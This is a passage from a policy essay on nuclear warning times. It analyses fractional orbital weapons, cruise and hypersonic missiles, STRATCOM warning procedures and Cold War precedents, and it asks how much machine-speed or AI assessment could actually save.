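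Fractional orbital weapons are better known for their ability to attack the United States from the south, where it has fewer warning radars. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2025), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, notes in a chart of missile threats that such a weapon can have a much shorter flight if it follows the usual ICBM direction, or can travel over the South Pole to avoid early warning. It cannot do both, because the southern route is about 30,000 km long and takes more than an hour at orbital speed. Satellites would detect the launch long before the weapon arrived, and a large south-facing radar that the United States built in Florida against the Soviet version still works.

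### The price of reaching orbit

A missile can carry much less into orbit than on a normal trajectory because the fuel a rocket needs rises steeply with the speed it must reach. Wright and Fetter modelled a missile like the American Minuteman III, which can carry 900 kg over 10,000 km on a normal trajectory. It could put only about 510 kg into a 120 km orbit, and the deorbit booster would take up part of that. They estimate that the missile would deliver between a third and a half of its usual warhead mass.

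An attacker might accept that loss to get past missile defences. The interceptors that protect the United States against ICBMs find their targets with infrared sensors, and 120 km up, the air would heat a fast-moving interceptor enough to blind its sensors. An orbital weapon at that height would pass underneath the defence, even on a northern route.

Whether orbital delivery is worthwhile depends on how well the defence works. If a country could deliver only a third as many warheads by orbit, but all of them would get through, it would gain only if it expected fewer than one in three of its ordinary warheads to penetrate. A country able to build orbital weapons could also equip its missiles with decoys, so Wright and Fetter doubt the trade would be attractive. They still regard evading defences as the most likely motive for building such weapons today. In its 2026 threat assessment, the US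 intelligence community also expects rivals to study American missile defence plans to shape their own missile programmes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*.

A government's reason for deploying the weapon affects how dangerous it is. A government that is confident its missiles could get through defences even after it has been attacked has less reason to fire them early or build more. Wright and Fetter therefore think that fractional orbital weapons could make a nuclear balance more stable if they were used only to penetrate defences. The possibility of a surprise attack would make it less stable.

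### A weapon mistaken for a satellite

The most alarming possibility is a weapon launched on a space rocket and mistaken for a satellite. The United States, China and Russia made 303 space launches in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. American warning crews detect these launches with the same satellites they use to detect missiles, and quickly recognise them as harmless from the launch site, the type of rocket, its ascent and the notice given to air traffic at least two days ahead. If an attacker imitated an earlier satellite launch, and the United States had not learned of the plan from spies or intercepted messages, Wright and Fetter see a good chance that the crews would classify the weapon as a satellite and ignore it.

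The first sign of an attack would then be the firing of the deorbit booster. In Wright and Fetter's examples, this gives eight to nine minutes of warning if the weapon comes down during its first orbit, and about four if the attacker leaves weapons in orbit for several hours until their paths cross the targets. These figures are upper limits, because a crew might mistake the burn for a routine change of orbit until they have tracked the object on its new path.

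Four to nine minutes would probably not be enough time to move the president and other leaders to safety. It might also not be enough to bring them into a conference, or even to tell them an attack was under way. No other long-range weapon in the debate comes so close to the six minutes in Lowther and McGiffin's article.

Measured from launch, however, this attack is slow. The weapon lands 30 to 70 minutes after lift-off in the first version, and 10 to 12 hours after the first launch in the second. American satellites would have seen the rocket rise, and analysts would have had longer to assess it than they would an ICBM. Only a few minutes of warning would remain at the end because analysts had not recognized the launch as part of an attack, even though they had enough time and sensors.

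### Doubts about the disguised attack

Wright and Fetter treat this attack as possible but extremely risky for the country that tried it. The first difficulty is secrecy, because a government that decided during a crisis to strike within hours would have no launch notice in place, and a launch without one would look suspicious. Wright and Fetter point out that an attacker could reduce this problem by announcing a launch early in a crisis and repeatedly changing the date, since space launches are often postponed.

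The disguise also limits the size of the attack. Several space rockets launched close together would arouse suspicion, so the attacker could use only one or two. These could threaten a handful of command centres but would leave the silos and submarines intact.

The warhead itself might fail, because its re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way down, would spend longer in the atmosphere than on a normal trajectory. Wright and Fetter estimate that the vehicle would absorb 1.6 to 2 times as much heat per unit of surface area. Russia has data from Soviet tests in the 1960s, but neither Russia nor China is known to have tested a modern long-range missile even on a depressed trajectory. Either country could disguise a test of the deorbit booster as a satellite manoeuvre, but a test that brought a re-entry vehicle back to Earth would be hard to hide. The absence of such tests therefore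 gives the United States some reassurance.

A country could instead station nuclear weapons in orbit well in advance. That would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, although nobody has yet developed a technical way to tell whether a satellite carries a warhead. The weapons would need maintenance, particularly to replace their tritium, which decays with a half-life of 12 years. Only some of them would be in the right place at any moment, and a spy or an intercepted message could expose them all.

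These objections would matter most to a government considering a surprise attack in calm conditions. A government that already believed an American nuclear strike was coming would give them less weight, because it might see killing the president and most possible successors as its best chance of preventing or reducing that strike. Wright and Fetter concede this, and it is why they think the weapon could be destabilising even if nobody ever fired it. Countries that feared such an attack might shorten their own decision-making in a crisis, leaving themselves less time to discover that a warning was false.

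### Remedies that need no faster software

Wright and Fetter's main proposal is to ensure that someone with the authority to retaliate would survive a surprise attack. In a severe crisis, the United States could move a presidential successor to a secure place, as it reportedly does during the State of the Union address, and brief that person on prepared response options. An adversary that knew about this arrangement could not count on a surprise attack to prevent an order to retaliate.

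Lowther and McGiffin also wanted responses prepared before an attack, but they would have left the rest to software. In Wright and Fetter's plan, a living successor decides, and can wait until explosions have shown that the attack is real. The plan depends on good communications and on someone recognising the crisis in time to move the successor. It would fail if an attack came without a crisis beforehand, though Wright and Fetter consider this very unlikely.

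They also suggest that the United States might announce that, during a crisis, it would shoot down any satellite launched without two days' notice. This would make the disguise harder to keep up, but a country that lost a genuine reconnaissance satellite might mistake the interception for the start of an attack.

The remaining proposals are diplomatic. The United States, Russia and China could agree to ban flight tests of re-entry vehicles on orbital paths and to follow strict rules for announcing satellite launches in a crisis. Wright and Fetter present these as confidence-building measures and accept that they would not rule out a surprise attack.

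### China's test of 2021

Most of the recent concern about orbital weapons stems from a single Chinese flight. According to the Washington Times (2022), it took place on 27 July 2021, and a glide vehicle re-entered the atmosphere after a fractional orbit and hit a target on the ground. The Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted in Roll Call's *Chinese and Russian ambitions in space pose threat, Pentagon warns* (2022), says the weapon flew about 40,000 km over more than 100 minutes, farther and longer than any earlier Chinese land-attack weapon.

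The test is an odd example of time compression, because those figures mean an ICBM would have arrived in about a third of the time. The flight showed that China could reach a target from an unexpected direction.

What China flew is still in dispute. After the Financial Times broke the story in October 2021, the Chinese government said it had carried out a routine test of a reusable space vehicle. In the podcast *A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System with a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle??*, arms control specialists Stein, Lewis and LaFoy (2021) considered several possibilities, including an intercontinental glider and a ballistic missile on a very high path. Stein added that a space shuttle is a hypersonic glider, so the Chinese and American explanations could describe much the same hardware.

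Wright and Fetter similarly point out that China first tested a space plane in September 2020, and that a country that can bring such a craft back from orbit has most of what it needs for an orbital weapon. Jaganath Sankaran, a missile defence scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, told the space news site Payload that the reported test was a significant political surprise but not much of a technological one.

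Wright and Fetter see little sense in combining an orbital weapon with a glider. The vehicle would lose more than a kilometre per second in the pull-up, much as a glider on an ordinary rocket does. It could then glide for more than 6,000 km, but this would take over 20 minutes and eliminate the advantage of short warning. The glider would also need heavier heat protection, and extra weight is a particular drawback when a rocket has to carry it into orbit. To escape the defences around its target, the glider would have to start its dive before it slowed below about 3 km per second, so it could not use its full range.

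Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to arrive quickly, but it doesn't explain why China flew the combination, if it did. China may have wanted a weapon that could avoid both radars and interceptors whatever the flight time, or it may have been testing a space plane after all. Wright and Fetter note that it is still unclear whether the returning vehicle was a true glider.

### American estimates of both arsenals

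According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's chart of May 2025, neither China nor Russia had fractional orbital weapons at that time. The agency expected China to have 60 by 2035 and Russia fewer than 12. It included these in its projections of 700 Chinese and 400 Russian ICBMs, so they would make up less than a tenth of either force. It also expected traditional ballistic missiles to remain the main threat to the United States.

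Russia's candidate for a fractional orbital weapon is the Sarmat, a very large ICBM that Vladimir Putin presented in 2018 as able to attack over either pole. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, describes the missile's development and its May 2026 test as a revival of the Soviet southern route. To be a fractional orbital weapon, a rocket powerful enough to fly that route also needs a booster to bring the warhead down.

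The projected growth in cruise missiles is much larger. The agency estimated that China had about 1,000 that could reach some part of the United States and that Russia had 300 to 600, and it expected each country to have 5,000 by 2035. Army Recognition's *Missile threats against the U.S. to quintuple by 2035* reports that the intelligence community's 2026 assessment puts the total missile threat at more than 3,000 now and over 16,000 by 2035. The categories in the 2025 chart add up to nearly the same totals, so the 2026 figures may not be independent evidence. By the chart's count, cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons would make up about nine tenths of the 2035 total.

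The chart has limits as evidence. The agency published it to illustrate the threats that Golden Dome would have to meet, and a ten-year forecast of another country's production is uncertain. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, noted that the chart appeared in place of a formal National Intelligence Estimate, which all the American intelligence agencies would have prepared together.

### Cruise missiles below the horizon

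A subsonic cruise missile is the slowest weapon in the debate. At 900 km an hour, it needs nearly three hours to cover 2,500 km. If someone detected it at launch, the president would have far more warning time than with any ballistic missile.

A cruise missile is hard to detect at all. It has a small jet engine and, at most, a small booster at launch, so it emits much less infrared for warning satellites to detect than an ICBM does. It can also take a roundabout route. If it flies 50 metres above flat ground, the curve of the Earth hides it from a ground-level radar until it is about 25 km away, roughly 100 seconds before impact. A radar on an aircraft 9 km up could in principle detect the same missile from about 360 km, or 24 minutes before impact. In practice, the missile's faint echo and reflections from the ground would reduce that distance.

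Changing the radar's position therefore gains more than 20 minutes, which is why senior officers have asked for better sensors. General Glen VanHerck, who led NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, told lawmakers in March 2023 that he had worried for three years about his "ability to provide threat warning and attack assessment". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD Boss Calls for Better Arctic Awareness* quotes the remark and reports that his successor, General Gregory Guillot, supported plans for new over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect objects beyond the curve of the Earth.

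In April 2025 Guillot told Congress he wanted a wider network that included over-the-horizon radar, fighter jets and satellites able to track moving aircraft and cruise missiles (The Watch, 2025). The Mitchell Institute (2025) also calls for a layered network of sensors in the air, on the surface and in space to watch the Arctic approaches. By March 2026 Guillot was listing cruise missiles and fractional orbital weapons among the main threats, and he told Congress that better tracking sensors were "more critical than ever", according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications.

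Lowther and McGiffin were right to worry that cruise missiles might strike the command system before the main attack. They also mention a Russian launcher built to look like a shipping container, which its maker says can fire cruise missiles from cargo ships, trains or trucks. If such an attack went undetected, the first warning would be an explosion. The ballistic missiles that followed would still take their usual time to arrive, but the president might have fewer ways to send an order.

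The same type of cruise missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and officers cannot tell which from a radar track. Even if they detected a missile an hour from the coast, they would not know whether a nuclear war was starting.

### The six-minute missile

The six-minute figure comes from hypersonic cruise missiles. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) gives a similar comparison for attacks on warships, in which a traditional cruise missile takes up to an hour to travel several hundred miles and a hypersonic one takes ten minutes or less.

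The six minutes, which at Mach 5 mean a launch about 540 km away, owe more to the short distance than to the engine. For a ballistic missile fired over a few hundred kilometres, a good approximation of the unpowered flight time is:

time = √(2 × distance ÷ g)

The cruise missile would cover 540 km in about five and a half minutes, and the rocket's burn adds perhaps one more. A ballistic missile fired from the same place would arrive at about the same time. Over 1,000 km, the ballistic missile would arrive first, in eight or nine minutes, while the cruise missile would need eleven. Submarines have been able to threaten coastal targets with ballistic missiles from short range for decades.

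A hypersonic cruise missile is easier to detect by radar than a subsonic one because it flies higher. Lowther and McGiffin put its cruising height at up to 100,000 feet, or about 30 km. At that height it would be above a coastal radar's horizon from about 620 km away, so a well-placed radar could track it for almost the whole six minutes.

The time-compression argument is strongest here because the defender has so little time. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, officers alert the president between four and nine minutes after an ICBM launch, and by then this missile might already have hit. Faster assessment could bring the alert forward, but the president would still not have enough time to think. Six minutes would allow only for a decision made in advance or a readiness to retaliate after impact.

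The attacker has to bring a ship, submarine or aircraft within a few hundred kilometres of the coast, where the defender may find it before it fires. Each further 1,000 km inland adds eleven minutes to the flight, if the missile can fly that far. Such a weapon could threaten leaders in a capital near the sea, but it could not destroy submarines on patrol. Missile silos deep inside the United States would be out of range, or the defender would have much longer warning of an attack on them.

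### Where pattern recognition could help

Faster computing can't help when no sensor has detected the weapon. With cruise missiles, however, a sensor sometimes picks up a signal that nobody notices. A low-flying missile may appear on one radar for a few seconds, vanish behind a hill and show up faintly on another. Software could link these detections into a track sooner than an operator watching each screen separately. New satellites and over-the-horizon radars would produce far more such detections, which would strengthen the case for pattern recognition. If the software found a subsonic missile an hour away, people would have plenty of time to check the result.

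A weapon disguised as a satellite is harder to identify, because the attacker copies the features that mark a launch as harmless. A program trained on past launches would learn to associate certain launch sites, rockets, climbs and advance notices with satellites, and the imitation would match on all four. The program might still detect details that are difficult to fake. For example, a rocket with an unusually heavy load would accelerate more slowly, and a supposed communications satellite might never transmit. Such clues could justify a closer look but would not prove that the object carried a warhead.

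Once the deorbit booster fires, software could tell a descent from a routine change of orbit as soon as tracking data arrived. That might save part of a minute when only a few minutes remain. Analysts would gain far more by raising the alarm earlier in the 30 minutes to 12 hours between launch and impact, when they would have time to check a software warning before anyone alerted the president.

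## Official procedures and where the minutes go

A fractional orbital weapon would shorten warning time, and how much of that loss faster software could recover depends on how the minutes are spent now. Crews spend some of them interpreting sensor data, which a computer might do faster, but during others everyone is waiting for a warhead to rise above a radar's horizon or for the president's advisers to come to the phone.

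### From launch to impact

Wright and Fetter set out the steps in a timeline for both an ICBM and a fractional orbital weapon. They credit the timeline to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who published a version in 2019 with the disarmament group Global Zero. It is an unofficial reconstruction. The table gives minutes after launch and assumes that American intelligence has already linked the orbital weapon's rocket to such attacks.

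| Step | ICBM | Fractional orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket's exhaust | 1 | 1 |
| Crews work out the launch site, type of rocket and path of ascent | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Warning teams report their confidence; commanders hear of the threat | 4 | 4 |
| Staff notify the president and bring advisers into a conference | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| The STRATCOM commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
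| Radar confirms the attack | 10 | 15 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | from 10 |
| The weapon fires its deorbit booster | – | 17–18 |
| Impact | 30 | 20 |

By minute four, the teams at STRATCOM and NORAD must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. Medium confidence is enough to start the call to the president. Analysis takes three of the thirty minutes in an ICBM attack, and reaching people and briefing the president takes six.

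The president's deliberation ends at minute 17 in this timeline, but it could in principle last longer. Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine-launched missiles. A president could therefore wait until about minute 28 to order the silo missiles to launch, though no planner would want so little margin. A timeline from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The published estimates of thinking time differ by four or five minutes, which is longer than the whole analysis step.

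At Congress's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, studied ways to give the president more time. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to drawing the process as a straight line from warning to launch. They expect leaders to move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out their options. They also note that a president may take as long as necessary, or decide not to use nuclear weapons at all. The deadline applies only to a president who wants to use weapons or communications before the attack destroys them.

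With a fractional orbital weapon, the deadline is much tighter. If launching the silo missiles takes two minutes, the president has only from minute 15 to minute 18 to give an order that satisfies the radar rule.

### What the conferences are for

Hays describes a series of secure conferences. The early ones assess the warning data, a missile attack conference coordinates the response once the evidence is stronger, and an execution conference oversees the transmission of nuclear orders. Each follows a script so that participants pass on the essential facts, record decisions correctly and complete the verification steps.

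Most warnings never reach the president. Chambers and colleagues write that advisers would probably confer among themselves first and end the call if they found the warning was false. This conference is one of the system's checks against error, along with the analysts who interpret the data and the requirement for a second kind of sensor. The analysts also consider the international situation, since a sudden report of a massive attack is less believable in a calm period than during a war.

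Skipping the conference would save five minutes in the timeline, but it would remove one of those checks. Officials have instead tried to make better use of the time. According to Chambers and colleagues, they rewrote the scripts to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation, and trained the military aides who accompany the president to help with the process. The study found that most senior advisers had barely practised for such a call. Rehearsals and reliable phone links could shorten the conference, but faster analysis of satellite data would only allow it to start earlier.

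### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology, the rule that a launch order must wait for radar, works because the same accident is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both satellites and radar. Solar glare can look like a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, but it does not produce the radar track of a warhead. A second infrared satellite can help crews locate a missile, but it does not satisfy the rule because it measures the same thing as the first.

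Published accounts differ on which steps must wait until the two-sensor rule is met. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, staff call the president on satellite evidence alone, and the rule only prevents the launch of silo missiles until radar has confirmed the attack. Chambers and colleagues write that a signal must meet the rule before officers assess it as a viable threat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) go further in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They write that the system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat.

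If the primer is right, the call to the president could not begin until minute 10 in an ICBM attack, or minute 15 in a fractional orbital one. Hays leans towards Wright and Fetter's account, suggesting that indications from the SBIRS satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Both accounts could be right if officers can start a conference on data from one sensor but need two sensors before they treat the attack as confirmed. That seems the most plausible reading, but the detailed rules are secret.

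Dual phenomenology protects against faulty sensors better than against faulty computers. During the false alarm of 1979, as Chambers and colleagues recall, someone had loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, so the error was in the computers that receive and display sensor data. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment would work at the same stage, where a mistake could make two independent sources appear to agree. Crews could still catch the error if they could also see what each sensor had detected separately.

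### How many minutes software could save

Wright and Fetter did not calculate how much time machine-speed assessment would save, but their timeline suggests at most three minutes, the time between minutes one and four when the analysis takes place. The actual saving would be smaller because crews identify a rocket partly by how it climbs. An ICBM's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and software would also have to wait for the ascent before analysing it.

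The table shows how many minutes earlier each event could happen. The "earliest order" is the first moment at which a fully briefed president could order the silo missiles launched while following the rules. It comes at minute 10 in an ICBM attack and minute 15 in a fractional orbital attack.

| Change to the procedure | Event | ICBM | Fractional orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant analysis, radar still required | President fully briefed | 3 | 3 |
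| Instant analysis, radar still required | Earliest order | 0 | 0 |
| Normal analysis, radar no longer required | Attack counts as confirmed | 6 | 11 |
| Normal analysis, radar no longer required | Earliest order | 0 | 5 |
| Instant analysis, radar no longer required | Earliest order | 3 | 8 |

With the radar rule in place, instant analysis would get the president briefed by minute 7 instead of minute 10, adding three useful minutes for discussion. But the president would still have to wait for radar, and faster computers wouldn't change when it detects the ICBM's warheads (minute 10) or the orbital weapon (minute 15).

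The largest figure, eleven minutes, comes from treating the satellite evidence as sufficient at minute 4 instead of waiting for radar until minute 15. A government could do this without any AI by changing the rule that requires dual phenomenology, so the eleven minutes are due more to the safeguard than to the slowness of the people who apply it. An advocate of AI might answer that better software would make satellite evidence reliable enough to stand alone, but that is a claim about accuracy, and showing that the software is fast would not support it.

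Even then, a president who waits for the conference and the briefing could give the order only five minutes earlier, or eight minutes earlier if the analysis were also instant. To use all eleven minutes, the government would have to let someone or something act at minute 4, before the president had joined the call. Lowther and McGiffin propose doing this by having the president choose the responses in advance.

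Machine-speed assessment looks most useful against a weapon disguised as a satellite, where the first sign of attack may come eight or nine minutes before impact. If crews responded to the deorbit burn at the pace of the timeline, the process would take three minutes for analysis, five for notification and conferencing, and one for briefing, so the briefing would end at about the moment of impact. Instant analysis would end the briefing two or three minutes earlier, which might be just long enough to launch the silo missiles if the president decided almost at once. With only four minutes of warning, the attack would be over before the conference had assembled, even with perfect software.

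### STRATCOM's instruction for warning crews

STRATCOM's Strategic Instruction 534-16 is the most detailed public document on how crews handle a warning. STRATCOM issued the 111-page instruction in September 2011, and the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act in November 2018. In July 2026 the institute's director, Peter Hayes (not the Peter Hays who wrote the Federation of American Scientists study), published *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026), which explains how the instruction divides the work of warning. "NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation.

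- Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites.
- Discrimination means analysing the event, including its location and direction, to decide whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies.
- Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer or by voice, with enough detail for commanders to act on.

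According to the instruction, how well the system performs each of these tasks is related to how often it produces anomalous reports. STRATCOM can adjust this relationship, but the possibility of such reports "can never be eliminated". A system set to catch fainter signals, or to report them sooner, will also pass on more mistakes. AI might improve this trade-off, but someone would still have to choose how to set the system.

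The instruction sets different priorities for strategic and theatre warning. Strategic warning, which informs the president about attacks on North America, must be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Theatre warning, which serves American forces in a particular region, puts speed first. Because theatre missiles have such short flight times, regional commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning, under which crews report as quickly as possible and accept that more reports will be false.

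The crew that first detects a theatre missile opens a call known as a First Detect First Report conference. It announces the launch, the country it came from and, where local plans require it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center listens in, works out whether the event is real and identifies any false information. If the report was wrong, the crew immediately cancels it. At the time of the instruction, ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could also receive satellite data directly, which saved the time needed to relay it from the United States.

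Theatre crews do have safeguards against sending a missile report by accident. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. The extra press takes only a second or two, but the instruction allows the site commander to drop it in a crisis or war, when a mistaken report could do the most harm. That makes sense for theatre defence, but it also shows how a demand for speed can weaken small checks.

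Hayes worries that a mistake in a theatre could spread. The same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations serve both kinds of warning, and the instruction lists wrongly classified missiles among the errors that crews must report. Hayes also doubts that any warning system can provide "unambiguous" information, and calls it "often misleading if not delusional" to design procedures around it. The instruction's statement about anomalous reports supports this criticism.

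The document is good evidence of STRATCOM's priorities but weaker evidence of how crews work today. It is 15 years old, and STRATCOM may have replaced it. The military has modernised its satellites and computers since 2011. In the released copy, the ten measures used to grade warning reports are blacked out, as is part of the procedure for a failure at both main processing sites. Hayes thinks the overall design still applies, but the released copy doesn't show how many seconds today's crews or software need.

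### Why troops can act on a doubtful warning

Soldiers who take shelter from a missile that does not exist lose a little time and sleep. If they ignore a real one, some of them may die. A rough rule from decision theory captures the difference. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, F the cost of acting on a false warning, and M the extra cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

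p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed attack on a base would be 999 times as bad as a needless trip to the shelter. The troops should then take cover if the warning has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. A system that sends many false reports can still be very useful to them, unless it sends so many that they stop listening.

For nuclear retaliation, by contrast, acting on a false warning is the worse mistake, because it would start a nuclear war. Launching promptly on a real warning would not make the incoming warheads any less destructive, so waiting loses only what a prompt launch could achieve that a later one could not. If a false launch were 99 times as bad as that loss, the president would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the attack was real before launching. The loss from waiting is larger, and the required certainty lower, for a country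 whose whole arsenal or leadership could be destroyed in the first strike.

Firing interceptors is much closer to taking shelter. A mistaken shot wastes an expensive missile and might alarm an adversary in a crisis, but it does not normally kill anyone. Many defensive measures can also be reversed. Troops can leave the shelter if the alert is cancelled, but Hays notes that nobody can disable an ICBM after launch.

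A government could apply the same reasoning inside the strategic system, where different responses need different levels of confidence. Moving a presidential successor to safety or getting command aircraft into the air does little harm if the warning is false. The government could do both on satellite evidence at minute 4, or sooner if software made the assessment faster, and still require radar confirmation before any launch. This would capture most of the benefit of speed without basing an irreversible decision on a single type of sensor.

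### The automation already in place

Computers already do much of the work between detection and the first human judgment. Saltini and colleagues describe algorithms that combine raw sensor data and characterise possible threats. When the data pass a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, the system automatically issues an alert. Other software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to check whether the alert is genuine.

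People check the results, but Saltini and colleagues write that short timelines leave much of the calculation to software set up in advance. Other programs present options to commanders, track which American forces are ready and write the coded launch messages once a human has decided. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred parts of this account from open sources. If it is broadly right, AI would replace older software for some of these tasks and would save less time than a comparison with unaided human crews suggests.

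The 2011 instruction describes some mundane automation, a processor that removes duplicate warnings. The system sends each warning over both a fast ordinary link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so without the processor one missile might look like two. Hayes infers from the instruction that officers called "walkers" move between consoles during an event to reconcile information that the computers keep separate, and he sees AI taking on more of this work.

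The number of launches may be a better reason for AI than the speed of any single missile. Hayes cites an estimate that crews operating the warning satellites from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see six to 20 missile launches in a quiet shift. In recent wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran, the combatants have sometimes fired hundreds in a day. A crew examining hundreds of launches could miss the dangerous one or rush its judgment. Software that sorted the launches would leave people more time for the few that might threaten North America.

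The warning system was under the same pressure in the last decade of the Cold War. Figures from a 1985 thesis, which Hayes reproduces, show that routine missile display conferences more than doubled from their level in the late 1970s, and that conferences to evaluate possible threats quadrupled. Only six events went on to a threat assessment conference, so nearly all the system's work was dismissing things that were not attacks. No comparable current figures are public.

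### Certainty as a way to gain time

Supporters of AI in early warning can argue for it as a way to protect human judgment rather than to hurry the president. Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for longer conferences with more people. On Wright and Fetter's timeline, saving three minutes on analysis could extend the five-minute conference step to eight, which would be a real improvement.

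It would depend on commanders spending the time that way. A faster assessment could just as easily lead to an earlier recommendation, particularly if participants feared losing communications. Hays also reports that some experts warn that automated aids at this stage could raise the risk of miscalculation, because human judgment is the last safeguard against an irreversible mistake.

An AI program might justify greater confidence before radar contact by finding patterns in infrared data that a crew would miss, or by comparing views from several satellites. But it would still be relying on one kind of sensor. The United States is adding large numbers of cheaper satellites, and Hays asks how much weight officers should give to their data when they have not gone through the strict certification that SBIRS has. Merging doubtful data with good data can raise confidence in an assessment without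 making it more accurate.

Before the current generation of AI existed, Chambers and colleagues similarly concluded that the United States could put reducing false alarms ahead of speeding up warning. Missile flight times limit the time available in a large attack, they wrote, so even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They made an exception for a cruise missile or glider aimed at the president's location. Detecting it a few minutes earlier might give the president enough time to escape, which would take pressure off the decision to launch.

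Chambers and colleagues saw more promise in looking for signs of an attack before any missile is launched. An adversary preparing a nuclear strike might disperse its mobile launchers or send unusual orders, and analysts who knew its routine could notice the change. American agencies constantly watched Soviet forces for such signs, but the researchers found that the practice had faded after the Cold War. Reviving it would compete with other intelligence work and might lead officials to read too much into an exercise. The researchers judged that risk manageable because such a warning would prompt planning and discussion instead of a launch, and people would have time to check it.

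## The Cold War record of short warning times

Critics of the time-compression argument often reply that leaders have lived with only minutes of warning before. Lowther and McGiffin accept that compression "is not a new phenomenon" but doubt that presidents can adapt again. The Cold War record helps test that doubt because by the early 1980s planners in Washington and Moscow were already working with warning times as short as those debated today.

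### From hours to minutes

Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but ICBMs could arrive in about 30 minutes. At first the United States had only radar to detect them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of northern radars that entered service in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice. Infrared satellites raised this to nearly 30 minutes in the 1970s because they could detect the missiles at launch, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington.

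Officials disagreed about whether 15 minutes was enough. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told a senator in 1961 that it would allow time to assess the warning, hold a conference with the president, send the order and launch all the bombers on alert along with some of the missiles. In an earlier study, the National Security Council's Planning Board had pointed out that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and had questioned whether the United States should ever launch missiles solely on the evidence of a warning system.

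Submarine-launched missiles cut the flight to about 15 minutes, and a submarine close to the coast could shorten it further, especially with a depressed trajectory. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the submarine missiles of the time could attack bomber bases on such trajectories from up to about 2,000 km away, and possibly 3,000 km. The flight would take about as long as bombers needed to escape or ICBMs needed to launch. At an average of 5 km per second, a missile covers 2,000 km in a little under seven minutes. Gronlund and Wright added that attacking hardened targets such as silos would require a manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle.

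American planners had worried about submarine missiles for decades. In 1968 Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, studied a "pindown" attack, in which warheads from submarines would explode above the silo fields to keep the American missiles from launching. A 1981 Pentagon report considered an attack on the command system itself. It allowed 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the attack on communications, and found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order. A missile on an ordinary ballistic arc can travel only about 200 km in that time, so the scenario seems to assume either a submarine very near the shore or an explosion high overhead, meant to damage electronics. The 3.5 minutes is shorter than the six minutes in Lowther and McGiffin's article, published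 38 years later.

### Pershing II as Moscow saw it

Soviet leaders had a similar fear. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. NATO saw this as a response to Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, but Soviet leaders saw it as a threatening escalation, according to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*.

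Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in 1992 that the only possible targets of Pershing II were the leaders in Moscow, because it could not reach most Soviet missiles. He said his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. His remarks appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials.

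The missile's stated range does not support Kataev's account. *Pershing II Weapon System* gives it as 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany. A missile with that range also could not have reached Moscow in the six minutes people often cited at the time. Its engines would bring it to about 4 km per second, and at that speed it would cover only about 1,400 km in six minutes, even in a straight line. An ordinary flight over 1,800 km takes about 11 minutes. Soviet planners may have credited the missile with more range than NATO did, or assumed the worst because they could not check its range.

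Under the Soviet procedure, even a missile that took 11 minutes from launch to impact would have left leaders almost no time to decide. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described the procedure in the same interview. Soviet satellites detected an American missile attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers considered it confirmed only once radar had established the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before impact. The leaders could then take more than ten minutes to decide, because the order took only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites.

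### The Soviet orbital missile

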